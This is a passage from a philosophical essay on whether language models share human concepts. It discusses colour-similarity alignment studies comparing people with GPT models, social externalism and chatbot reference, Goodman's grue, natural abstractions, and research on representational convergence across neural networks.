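Researchers usually compare two people's judgements by correlating their ratings pair by pair. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, point out that this assumes what is in dispute, that one person's experience of a red sample corresponds to the other's experience of the same sample. They therefore used unsupervised alignment, which searches for the best match without information about which items are the same.

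### How the alignment works

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. The procedure applies the scoring from the three-item example to 93 colours, which can be paired in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways.

1. For each group, the researchers make a table of the average difference between every two colours and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
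2. A program receives the two tables without colour labels. It starts from a random set of weights, where the weight *Wᵢₖ* says how strongly it pairs colour *i* in the first table with colour *k* in the second.
3. It adjusts the weights to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
4. The search can get stuck on a pairing that no small change improves, so the program repeats it from hundreds of starting points and keeps the result with the lowest mismatch.
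5. The researchers put the labels back and count how many colours have themselves as their most strongly weighted partner. Guessing would give one in 93, or about 1.1%.

The quantity that the program minimises is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{GWD}=\min_{W}\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}W_{ik}\,W_{jl}\,(D_{ij}-E_{kl})^2$$

Here *Dᵢⱼ* is the difference between colours *i* and *j* in the first table, and *Eₖₗ* is the difference between *k* and *l* in the second. The sum grows when the program pairs *i* with *k* and *j* with *l* but *Dᵢⱼ* and *Eₖₗ* are unequal. During the search, an extra term favours spreading the weights over several partners, which makes the minimum easier to find. The program drops this term when it chooses the final result.

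### People with typical and colour-blind vision

In the 2025 study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, took part online. They saw two coloured discs at a time, for a quarter of a second, and rated how different the discs looked. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few to reconstruct one person's colour space, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared groups. They repeated each comparison with 20 random selections.

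When both groups had typical vision, on average 51% of the colours matched the same colour in the other group, and 94% had the right colour among their five most strongly weighted matches. Two colour-blind groups matched each other about equally well, at 57% and 95%. Between a group with typical vision and a colour-blind group, the figures fell to 3.8% and 11.7%, not far above the 1.1% and 5.4% expected by chance.

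An ordinary correlation would have hidden much of this difference. In the paper's detailed example, the typical and colour-blind tables correlated at 0.66, although the alignment did no better than guessing. Reds and greens lay close together in the colour-blind table, but much of the rest resembled the typical table. The colour-blind participants also used a slightly different rating scale, which could have added to the mismatch, but red-green colour-blindness seems the more likely main cause.

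So for people with typical vision, the 93 colours seem to be lopsided enough for a good match, at least at the level of groups. This does not quite rule out an inverted spectrum, because the choice of samples can make a set of colours lopsided. If an experimenter chose many reds and few greens from a perfectly symmetrical colour space, the program could use the uneven selection to tell the reds from the greens. But someone whose reds and greens were reversed would still give the same ratings as everyone else, because in a symmetrical space the reversal changes no distances. The argument against inversion needs the colour space itself to be lopsided, as it is for yellow and blue.

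Pooling also hides differences between individuals. A few people with unusual colour experience would hardly affect an average across 128 people, and Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study "could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that studying those differences would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

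### Language models

In the 2024 study, Kawakita and colleagues compared the human ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue light. The researchers asked the models to rate the difference between the colours in each pair from 0 to 7, and averaged five runs. They also calculated differences from the red, green and blue (RGB) values and from CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which short distances roughly match the differences people see.

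| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched to themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The comparison in which GPT-4 appears to match people better than people match one another is misleading. This study pooled all 426 people with typical vision, so roughly 16 of them rated each pair, compared with about five in the groups of 128. The larger pool gives a less noisy table, which is easier to match.

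The GPT-4 result is impressive, and the poor scores for RGB and CIELAB make it unlikely that the model just applied a standard formula to the codes. It is weaker as evidence about language because, as Kawakita and colleagues say, GPT-4 may have learned from images as well as text. GPT-3.5 learned only from text, and although it tended to pair colours with similar ones, it found the exact match for only about one in nine. The study cannot show whether its lower score is due to the lack of images or to its being a less capable model. The hex codes also gave both models three numbers already adapted to human eyes, which a word like "crimson" would not. Other researchers have compared models' similarity judgements with people's in six sensory domains, and have looked for colour structure inside the models themselves.

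CIELAB scored close to chance in the table even though it maps the same colours that people rated, so a failed alignment does not mean that two systems are about different things. It also does not mean that two people use a word differently, since a colour-blind man who orders a red bicycle wants the same colour as anyone else who orders one. A defender of the pattern view can answer that his *words* have the usual structure, as Shepard and Cooper found when they gave colour-blind people only the names. That seems right, and it suggests that for sharing "red" in conversation, the structure of the vocabulary matters more than the structure of what each person sees.

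### What a unique match would settle

Suppose a future experiment found a perfect match between two people's colour ratings, and no other way of matching them came close. If both people had the same range of colour experiences, this would rule out Locke's reversal, because any reshuffling would have changed some of the ratings. It would not rule out that one of them had entirely different experiences arranged in the same pattern. Someone who thinks an experience of colour is nothing more than its relations to other experiences will deny that this is a real possibility, but the match cannot settle whether they are right.

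A structural match would also not establish that both parties had experiences. Kawakita and colleagues treat such a match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. They give language models as the example, since they do not claim that GPT-4 is conscious even though its ratings align with people's. The philosopher Allen makes the same distinction in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Even calling the match necessary assumes that the ratings reflect what colours look like, but people may also rely on what they know about colours.

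A match is more useful for settling reference, provided that both sides are already about colour, because we could then use it to work out which of the model's representations goes with which colour. But it cannot establish that the model's representations are about colour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives two other explanations for such a correspondence. It could be a coincidence, or the model could be tracking something else with the same structure. For a text-only model, the obvious candidate is the way people talk about colour. Since that talk largely reflects how the colours are related, a model that represented only the talk might match just as well.

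To solve this, Williams asks whether the system uses the correspondence to succeed at something. Rats have brain cells whose connections mirror the layout of places they know. If a rat uses this internal map to plan a route, errors in the map will send it the wrong way, which is a good reason to say that the map represents the places. Similarly, a language model might advise a decorator which of two paints is closer in colour to her curtains. The model deals only in text, but whether its advice is good depends on the paint. Williams thinks text-only models may represent the world in this way, though he regards their confinement to text as a real obstacle.

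*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) similarly holds that reference to things in the world requires causal and historical links to them as well as structure, though structure may be enough for words like "and". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) denies that text-only models have what is needed, because they learn patterns in what people say about the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that words have the relations they do partly because people used them to refer to things, so a model trained on the words might acquire a derivative kind of reference. If it does, its reference depends on the history of the people who produced the pattern as well as on the pattern itself.

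## The view that concepts are shared by joining a language community

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years. The man knows that it makes his wrists and fingers ache, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. When his thigh starts to hurt, he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

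His reaction suggests that he meant by "arthritis" what the doctor meant. If the word had referred to whatever fitted his own beliefs, he would have been right about his thigh, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and physical history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh. There the same sentence is true, and the man is thinking about a different condition. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word.

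Social externalism is the view that what a concept refers to depends partly on how the thinker's language community uses the associated word. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell Hilary Putnam's case of a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word refers to beeches even though she has no beliefs that distinguish them from elms. Putnam's explanation was that she relies on experts who can tell the trees apart.

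A speaker still has to know something about what a word refers to. Putnam thought there would be little point in discussing tigers with someone who pointed at a snowball and asked whether it was one. But a speaker needs to know only a little, and that does not obviously include having seen a tiger.

Social externalism also offers an answer to Newman's objection that a pattern of relations does not determine what the pattern is about. People who had beeches in front of them settled what "beech" refers to, and later speakers inherit the reference with the word. A text-only model might inherit it too, if it counts as one of those speakers.

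### What a system represents

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied social externalism to machines in 2021. His main example is a medical triage chatbot, which asks patients about their symptoms by text and recommends what to do. To understand "I have a rash", the chatbot would need the concept of a rash. Butlin argues first that such a program could represent rashes, and then that its concept could be the same one humans have.

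Butlin starts from the idea that representing something is a kind of job. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because its job is to carry information about that level, which is also why it can be wrong. He holds that the jobs of a system's parts follow from the job of the whole. A triage chatbot has to recommend suitable action, so it needs an accurate record that the patient has, say, a red patch on the calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is wrong, the advice probably will be too. This is a reason to think the record is about the patient's calf and not just the patient's words.

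Butlin contrasts the chatbot with GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict the next word. He thinks that GPT-3 needs to represent only facts about text to continue a text in a likely way. He considers the objection that GPT-3 got 64.3% of the questions right on a trivia test, and replies that it could do so by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing anything about the two kings. He also expects such a system to repeat common misconceptions.

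Butlin holds that people's later use of GPT-3 to answer questions makes no difference to what it represents, because only a system's proper functions determine that. He distinguishes an artefact's proper function, the performance that guided its makers in shaping it, from any use people find for it afterwards. Opening paint tins with a screwdriver, for example, does not change what the manufacturer designed it to do.

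GPT-3's task of predicting text may not settle what it represents, because the best way to predict a text may be to represent what the text is about. A program that predicts the next move in written records of chess games would predict better if it tracked the pieces, even if its makers cared only about the records. How common sentences are also explains less about a model's answer when the question is new. Perhaps nobody has written down whether Richard I's successor could have met Chaucer. If so, a model that answers correctly must be combining information, though a defender of Butlin could say that it is still information about text.

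Having the concept "rash" takes more than representing rashes, which a simple detector might also do. The concept must also combine freely with others. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, a creature that can think that its skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that its skin is green. Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker form of this ability, in which the creature would have the new thought if it saw green skin, from a stronger form, in which it can put the thought together without seeing any.

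Butlin sees no reason why a chatbot could not have the stronger form, and he thinks it would be useful. For example, when a patient mentions a rash, a good triage program would consider shingles and choose its next question to test that possibility, even though the patient hasn't mentioned it.

### How a chatbot could inherit a reference

Butlin argues that three accounts of how people acquire concepts from one another would each apply to a chatbot that could represent things outside the text and combine its representations freely.

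On the account that goes back to Putnam and Burge, speakers share concepts through deference, which means that they tend to bring their use of a word into line with that of people who know better. Butlin imagines a chatbot that applies the word "tattoo" to ink marks on the skin. When a patient consults it about a rash caused by drawing on himself with a marker pen, it calls the drawing a tattoo, and the patient corrects it. If the chatbot then stops using the word for such marks, this is a reason to say that it has the concept "tattoo".

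Laura and François Schroeter base their account on people's automatic assumption that thoughts using the same concept are about the same thing. A woman who thinks about Venus twice using the same concept does not need evidence that both thoughts concern the same planet. People treat one another's words similarly, so someone who first hears of a "prairie style" of architecture acquires a concept that is automatically about whatever the phrase is about. According to the Schroeters, this habit links many people's thoughts into a representational tradition with a single reference. A chatbot would join the tradition for "shingles" by treating a patient's use of the word and its own stored information as being about the same disease.

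Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold that a concept refers to what the thinker uses it to keep track of, and that other people can be instruments for this. A man who cannot recognise a curlew's call may know that curlews are nearby because his friend tells him when she hears one. His concept tracks curlews through her. In the same way, a chatbot could track headaches through patients' reports. Some patients will be mistaken or lying, but people's reports about birds can be mistaken too.

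The tracking account is the least demanding for the chatbot, since it does not require an intention to follow anyone's usage. But a symbol that becomes active when patients report headaches also tracks the reports, so the account needs to include a reason why the symbol refers to headaches rather than to the reports. Butlin would presumably appeal to the chatbot's job, because its advice is good only if it suits the patient's actual condition. A program that only predicted the next line of the conversation would need only the reports. The success of this account therefore depends on Butlin's earlier claim about functions.

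Butlin admits that a chatbot would have an odd conception of headaches, with excellent textbook knowledge and no experience of pain. He argues that this does not rule out sharing the concept, since Burge's patient and his doctor also had different conceptions of arthritis. Some philosophers think that a few concepts, such as "pain" and "red", require the experience itself. Butlin thinks that even if they are right, a chatbot could have a concept good enough for understanding the word.

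### Models trained on tasks

Developers still train language models to predict text, but they usually add training that rewards good answers or completed tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that when people's judgements supply the scores, this training can give a text-only model the kind of causal history that reference requires.

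Butlin's own definition of a proper function supports a similar conclusion. He defines it as a performance that guided an artefact's production or modification, and reinforcement learning modifies the model according to its performance. His contrast between predictors and chatbots now often applies to two stages in making the same model.

The model's new functions depend on what earned the scores. If human raters rewarded answers that sounded right, the training may have selected for sounding right. If a model earned its scores by writing computer programs that passed tests, it has a function that concerns programs, which does not support the argument about "rash". That argument is strongest if the scores depended on what was actually wrong with patients. Simulated tasks are harder to assess. If a model learns to book flights on a mock website, it is unclear whether its function concerns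 flights or only the website.

Tools such as search engines and thermometers give a model information about the present state of the world. But if users connect a tool after training, Butlin's distinction seems to count this as merely a later use, unless the training prepared the model for tools of that kind. Two identical models might read a thermometer and adjust a boiler equally well, though only one was trained with thermometers. It would be strange if only that one represented the temperature. Any theory that makes representation depend on history faces this difficulty, for animals as well as machines.

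Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that further training changes anything important. They say that models learn to predict tokens, the chunks of text they process, throughout training, so any beliefs the models have are about tokens. This is a fair description of training on example answers, but it is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the model may be given only a score for the whole attempt instead of a correct next token.

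### Theories of meaning without human conditions

Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that externalism is the right kind of theory for machines, but that existing versions include conditions only people meet. Their main example is Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone names a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker, each of whom intends to use it for the same person as the speaker before. They want to keep the account's general pattern and remove details that merely reflect how humans happen to do things.

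Cappelen and Dever apply this view to an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which classifies a woman named Lucie as a high-risk borrower. They think that looking inside the network for the meaning of its output is like examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it has value. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended to follow anyone's usage, but it was trained to match the labels "high risk" and "low risk" that programmers gave to the records of past borrowers. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training ties the output to the property of being high risk, as pointing might tie a human word to what it refers to.

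The details of the training can then affect what the network's output refers to. Suppose a programmer accidentally labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The output might refer to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people.

Even the scoring formula used in training may matter. Suppose a borrower is high risk, but the network lowers its estimated probability of this from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, rises only from about 1.96 to 2.00 (less than 2%). The log-loss score, which uses the logarithm of the probability, rises from 2 to 3 (50%). Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. If the network is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, the two formulas could tie its output to different properties.

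Cappelen and Dever choose between such possibilities by asking which interpretation would give the system's users the most knowledge. This test makes sense for a bank that wants to learn from SmartCredit, but it is a weak basis for saying that a machine *shares* a concept, because the chosen interpretation could change with the users' needs while the machine stayed the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that it is often useful to interpret a model's output as if a competent speaker had produced it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning because it rests on a pretence.

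SmartCredit is also an easier case than a language model, which learns most words without anyone labelling examples for it. For names, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text about a Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to the proposal as it stands, but an obvious repair is to count information from the current conversation too, since the customer's own file is the source of the model's statements about him.

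### Deferring and imitating

Mandelkern and Linzen think that standard externalism may already cover language models. They imagine a student called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail with the same shape as his message, the trail would not be about anyone. Luke's message is about Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model that learns from the same sentence gets the name from the same community, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether that makes it a member.

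The main disagreement is over intention. Kripke pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor, so passing on a reference takes some intention to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention required must be very slight, because small children refer to things without any idea of a language community. They do not claim to know whether models have even this slight intention.

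Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have the required intention. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which of her two concepts led her to speak. They claim that a model has only one vector, or list of numbers, for "bat", so nothing inside it could determine which meaning is intended. But a model has a single vector for "bat" only at the start of processing. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains, models learn to represent words differently depending on context. A model discussing flying mammals may well represent "bat" differently from one discussing cricket. This removes one reason for denying that a model could have intentions, though it does not prove that it has them.

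They also imagine a community that produces exactly the same texts as English speakers but means something very different by the words. A model trained on those texts would be the same as one trained on English, which they take to show that models are not sensitive to whether their output makes sense to anyone. An externalist can accept the example, since Luke too would have typed the same message if "Peano" had named someone else, and his message would then have been about that person.

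Burge's example of the arthritis patient suggests a more practical way to tell deference from imitation. The patient changes his mind because the doctor knows more about arthritis, whatever most people say. A program that only imitated common usage would keep saying that arthritis can occur in the thigh if enough people wrote that. Researchers could give a chatbot the same correction from a rheumatologist and from an insistent layman, then see how it used the word in new cases. If it accepted the correction equally from both, it would not be deferring to experts in Putnam's sense.

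Memory complicates the comparison. The patient will presumably remember the correction next week, but a correction during a chat does not usually change the model, so it may repeat the mistake with the next user. The developers can correct it by retraining the model or updating its reference material. In that case, the disposition to follow expert usage may belong to the model and its developers together.

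### Machines that only converse

Although Putnam helped to establish externalism, he did not think that a machine could refer to apples just by talking about them. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he imagined two machines talking to each other about the countryside. They could not see an apple and report it, or decide to buy one and go to a shop. He accepted that they had a weak causal link to apples through the people who built them. But if all the apples in the world disappeared, the machines would go on talking about them just as before, and he concluded that they did not refer to apples at all.

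Donald Davidson raised a related doubt about Turing's test in 1990. He argued that the meaning of words depends on how they are connected with objects and events around the speaker, and that a judge who sees only text cannot observe those connections. His argument affects both what the test can establish and what a machine can mean.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply with the example of Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows him text and sends out messages from his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would think he meant it. He cannot see or pick an apple either, so Putnam's conditions look too strict. But the example is persuasive partly because we assume that Izzy is conscious and wants to get out. Someone who doubts that a machine wants anything could agree that Izzy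 means what he writes and still doubt that the machine does.

A triage chatbot also differs from Putnam's machines in that it talks to people. If everyone stopped getting rashes, patients would stop reporting them, and the chatbot's records would change. The chatbot is sensitive to rashes only indirectly, but so is a doctor who gives advice by letter. Putnam's argument is strongest against a model that only continues text and never receives new information.

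### Reference and understanding

If Butlin's argument succeeds, a chatbot can reach the third of the four grades of sharing, the same reference, without the others. Putnam's speaker refers to elms without being able to identify one, and a chatbot could refer to red without arranging the colours as people do or having any experience of them.

Reference alone falls well short of understanding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the same meaning as the original, but the photocopier understands nothing about pesticides. *The Vector Grounding Problem* does not claim that grounded models understand anything, and Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. Butlin does claim that chatbots could understand, but he also requires them to combine concepts freely and use them in a task.

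Brian Loar shows how people can misunderstand each other even when they refer to the same thing. In his example, two people watching a man being interviewed on television do not realise that they also see him on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other takes the remark to be about the man on the train. Butlin, following Simon Prosser, argues that a shared word normally prevents this kind of misunderstanding. Someone who hears that beech trees are native to Britain draws conclusions about beeches directly, without wondering which trees the speaker meant. A chatbot that had acquired "beech" from the same community could do the same.

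For a patient, the chatbot's verdicts matter as much as its reference, and social externalism does not predict how often they will be wrong.

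## The view that most human categories are not peculiar to humans

A chatbot may take the meaning of "beech" from English speakers and still be unable to tell a beech from an elm. On the last of the four views, a machine would classify things largely as people do anyway, because differences in the world make some groupings more useful than others. Beeches differ from elms in many ways at once, so any system that has to make predictions about trees will benefit from separating them, whatever its body or language. The main difficulty for this view is that things can be grouped in far more ways than anyone uses.

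### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first dug up in 2041 would be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

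An obvious objection is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2040 and to green things not examined before then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as applying to grue things examined before 2040 and to bleen things not examined before then, so for her "green" is the word that mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because people have often used it in successful predictions and have never used "grue". On this account, a machine that learned from human writing would pick up the human habit, but one that started from scratch might not.

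In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine pointed out that a child who hears "yellow" applied to a few samples can extend the word to new cases only if some things already seem more alike to her than others. She could not learn this sense of similarity entirely from samples, because she needs some of it to learn from samples at all. Quine concluded that part of it is innate. He thought natural selection explained why it works so well, because animals that generalised badly tended to die before reproducing.

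Selection can't be the whole answer to Goodman, though. An ancestor who expected the next ripe berry to be grue would have picked the same berries as one who expected it to be green, because both lived long before 2040. A better explanation is that sorting by grue requires a creature to track the date as well as the light, while sorting by green requires only the light. This difference remains even though each of Goodman's two pairs of words can be defined in terms of the other. Likewise, a program that receives camera images but not the date cannot sort things into grue and bleen.

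This deals with grue but not with the groupings that a machine could make from its readings alone. A program connected to a spectrometer could group all surfaces that reflect more than half the light in one narrow band, without needing a clock. Quine accepted that the human sense of similarity is partly parochial. He wrote that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles", because it helps people find food but matters little to physics. He also thought that science gradually replaces the innate standards. For example, a marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but zoologists class it with the kangaroo. Quine therefore gives two reasons to expect a machine to share a human category. Either the machine has similar sensors and needs, or science would keep the category. Neither reason obviously applies to many everyday words, such as "tree".

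### What still matters far away

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why other minds might share everyday categories too. Most of the detail in any one place makes no difference to things far away from it. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a gear. Each piece of the metal rattles slightly, but once we know how the whole gear is turning, the rattling in one piece tells us nothing about the rattling in a distant piece. The rotation is also easy to find out, because any part of the gear reveals it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases and makes three claims:

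1. for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away;
2. these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language, for example when they talk about trees, pencils and apples;
3. a wide variety of other minds would learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth and David Lorell give the third claim a mathematical basis in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. Suppose that *X₁* and *X₂* are two large flocks of starlings, and that Λ is a description of what starlings are generally like. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. One is that, given Λ, neither flock provides any further information about the other:

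$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The other is that a learner could work out Λ from either flock alone.

Suppose a second learner has its own description, Λ′, which it could also work out from either flock. Once we fix Λ, the two flocks vary independently. If Λ′ could still vary, both flocks would vary with it, so they would not be independent. Fixing Λ therefore fixes Λ′, so the first learner's description determines the second's. If both descriptions meet both conditions, each determines the other. Two speakers could then use a word for this shared quantity, though they would still have to find out which word went with which quantity.

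The theorem assumes that the learners make the same predictions about the same observations. A bat and a person have different observations, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. It also does not establish whether everyday words name natural latents, which is Wentworth's second claim.

The first claim has not been proved either. Wentworth has sometimes supported it with his Telephone Theorem, which says that as information passes down a long chain, each piece is, in the limit, either preserved perfectly or lost completely. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, a critical guide, points out that the theorem puts no limit on how much survives, so it would hold even for a line of monks who each copied a long book without a mistake. Nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had still been no major experiments. The most relevant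 evidence has come from other researchers, who compare neural networks.

### How researchers measure convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn from either are supposed to arrive at the same model of the world that produced them.

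"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different neural networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions. This tendency could play the role Quine gave to the innate sense of similarity.

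Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, some networks trained only on pictures would end up with the same similarity structure as those trained only on text. The proof concerns networks trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, such a network's similarity score for two items is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. For example, if sand appears in 10% of scenes, sea in 20% and both in 6%, chance would predict 2%, so the ratio is 3. In the idealised world, these ratios would be the same for pictures and descriptions, which is why the two similarity structures would match.

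To test real networks, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia:

1. a vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption;
2. for each item, a program finds the ten nearest pictures according to the vision network and the ten nearest captions according to the language model;
3. it counts how many of the ten are the same items, and averages the result over the whole collection.

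If the two networks agree on two of the ten neighbours of a lighthouse, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. Guessing would score about 0.01 in a collection of 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences.

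They also acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions do not correspond one to one. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" very well. Touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

### Tests and criticisms in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can appear to agree more for reasons unrelated to the world. Some measures find similarity between unrelated data when a network uses many numbers to represent each item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a close match by luck. To correct for both problems, they randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only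 agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's performance. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in similarity with model size. The nearest-neighbour measure hardly changed, with a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that networks become more alike in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are, which they call the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

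Even agreement about neighbours depends on the number of items to choose from. In a small collection, two networks may both match a picture of a car with the only other car. In a large one, a vision network might choose a car in the same position while a language model chooses a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the ten-neighbour agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so agreement remained possible.

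The score did remain stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to be the whole explanation. In a smaller test with sound recordings, better language models did not agree more with the audio network.

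Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies appear to conflict because they use tests of different strength. Two networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, but not the other way round. They also question Gröger and colleagues' correction, which changed the correlation between model size and overall similarity from 0.68 to −0.85 for one family of language models. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the trend stayed positive. They therefore regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

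*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that networks also share a larger structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language networks just joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this agreement was the local kind that other researchers had already measured.

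Agreement about broad categories may matter most for sharing words. Two people can understand "car" while disagreeing about which of a thousand cars is most like a particular red hatchback. Koepke and colleagues have good evidence against a single shared representation, but their results are compatible with many shared categories.

It is less clear that the agreement comes from the world itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, choosing subjects that interested them. Huh and colleagues admit that researchers also tend to design systems that resemble people. A version of Goodman's problem arises here too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks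 can have the same similarity structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. Agreement on Wikipedia pictures therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on radar images of the same scenes.

### Object concepts from text

Broad categories also emerge when a network learns only to predict text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model receives a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must supply the word. They tested 1,854 everyday objects. Given 24 examples of the task, the language model LLaMA3-70B produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues then compared the model's internal representations of the descriptions, taken just before it produced each word, with human judgements.

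In one comparison, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 63.2% of their choices, where guessing would give 33%. Even a perfect predictor could reach only about 67.7%, because people disagree with one another. An older method that gives each word a single fixed representation reached 48.1%. The model's representations also put 92% of the objects into the same broad categories as people did, with animals and food forming distinct clusters. The representations also predicted how people rated objects on 52 scales, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82.

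Xu and colleagues compared 67 models and found that the better ones organised the objects in more similar ways, which they see as support for the Platonic hypothesis. But all these models learned from human writing, so they may have converged on how people organise objects rather than on divisions that any mind would find. In the model, human body parts were closer to man-made objects than other animals were, which favours this explanation because it matches earlier findings about people. A zoologist would put a hand much nearer to a paw than to a hammer, so the model seems to have learned a human arrangement rather than a biological one.

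The results therefore give at least as much support to the view that the pattern of language is enough. But when Xu and colleagues compared the model's representations with human similarity judgements, they found that the representations fell short most on colour, followed by texture and shape.

### Concepts that people have no words for

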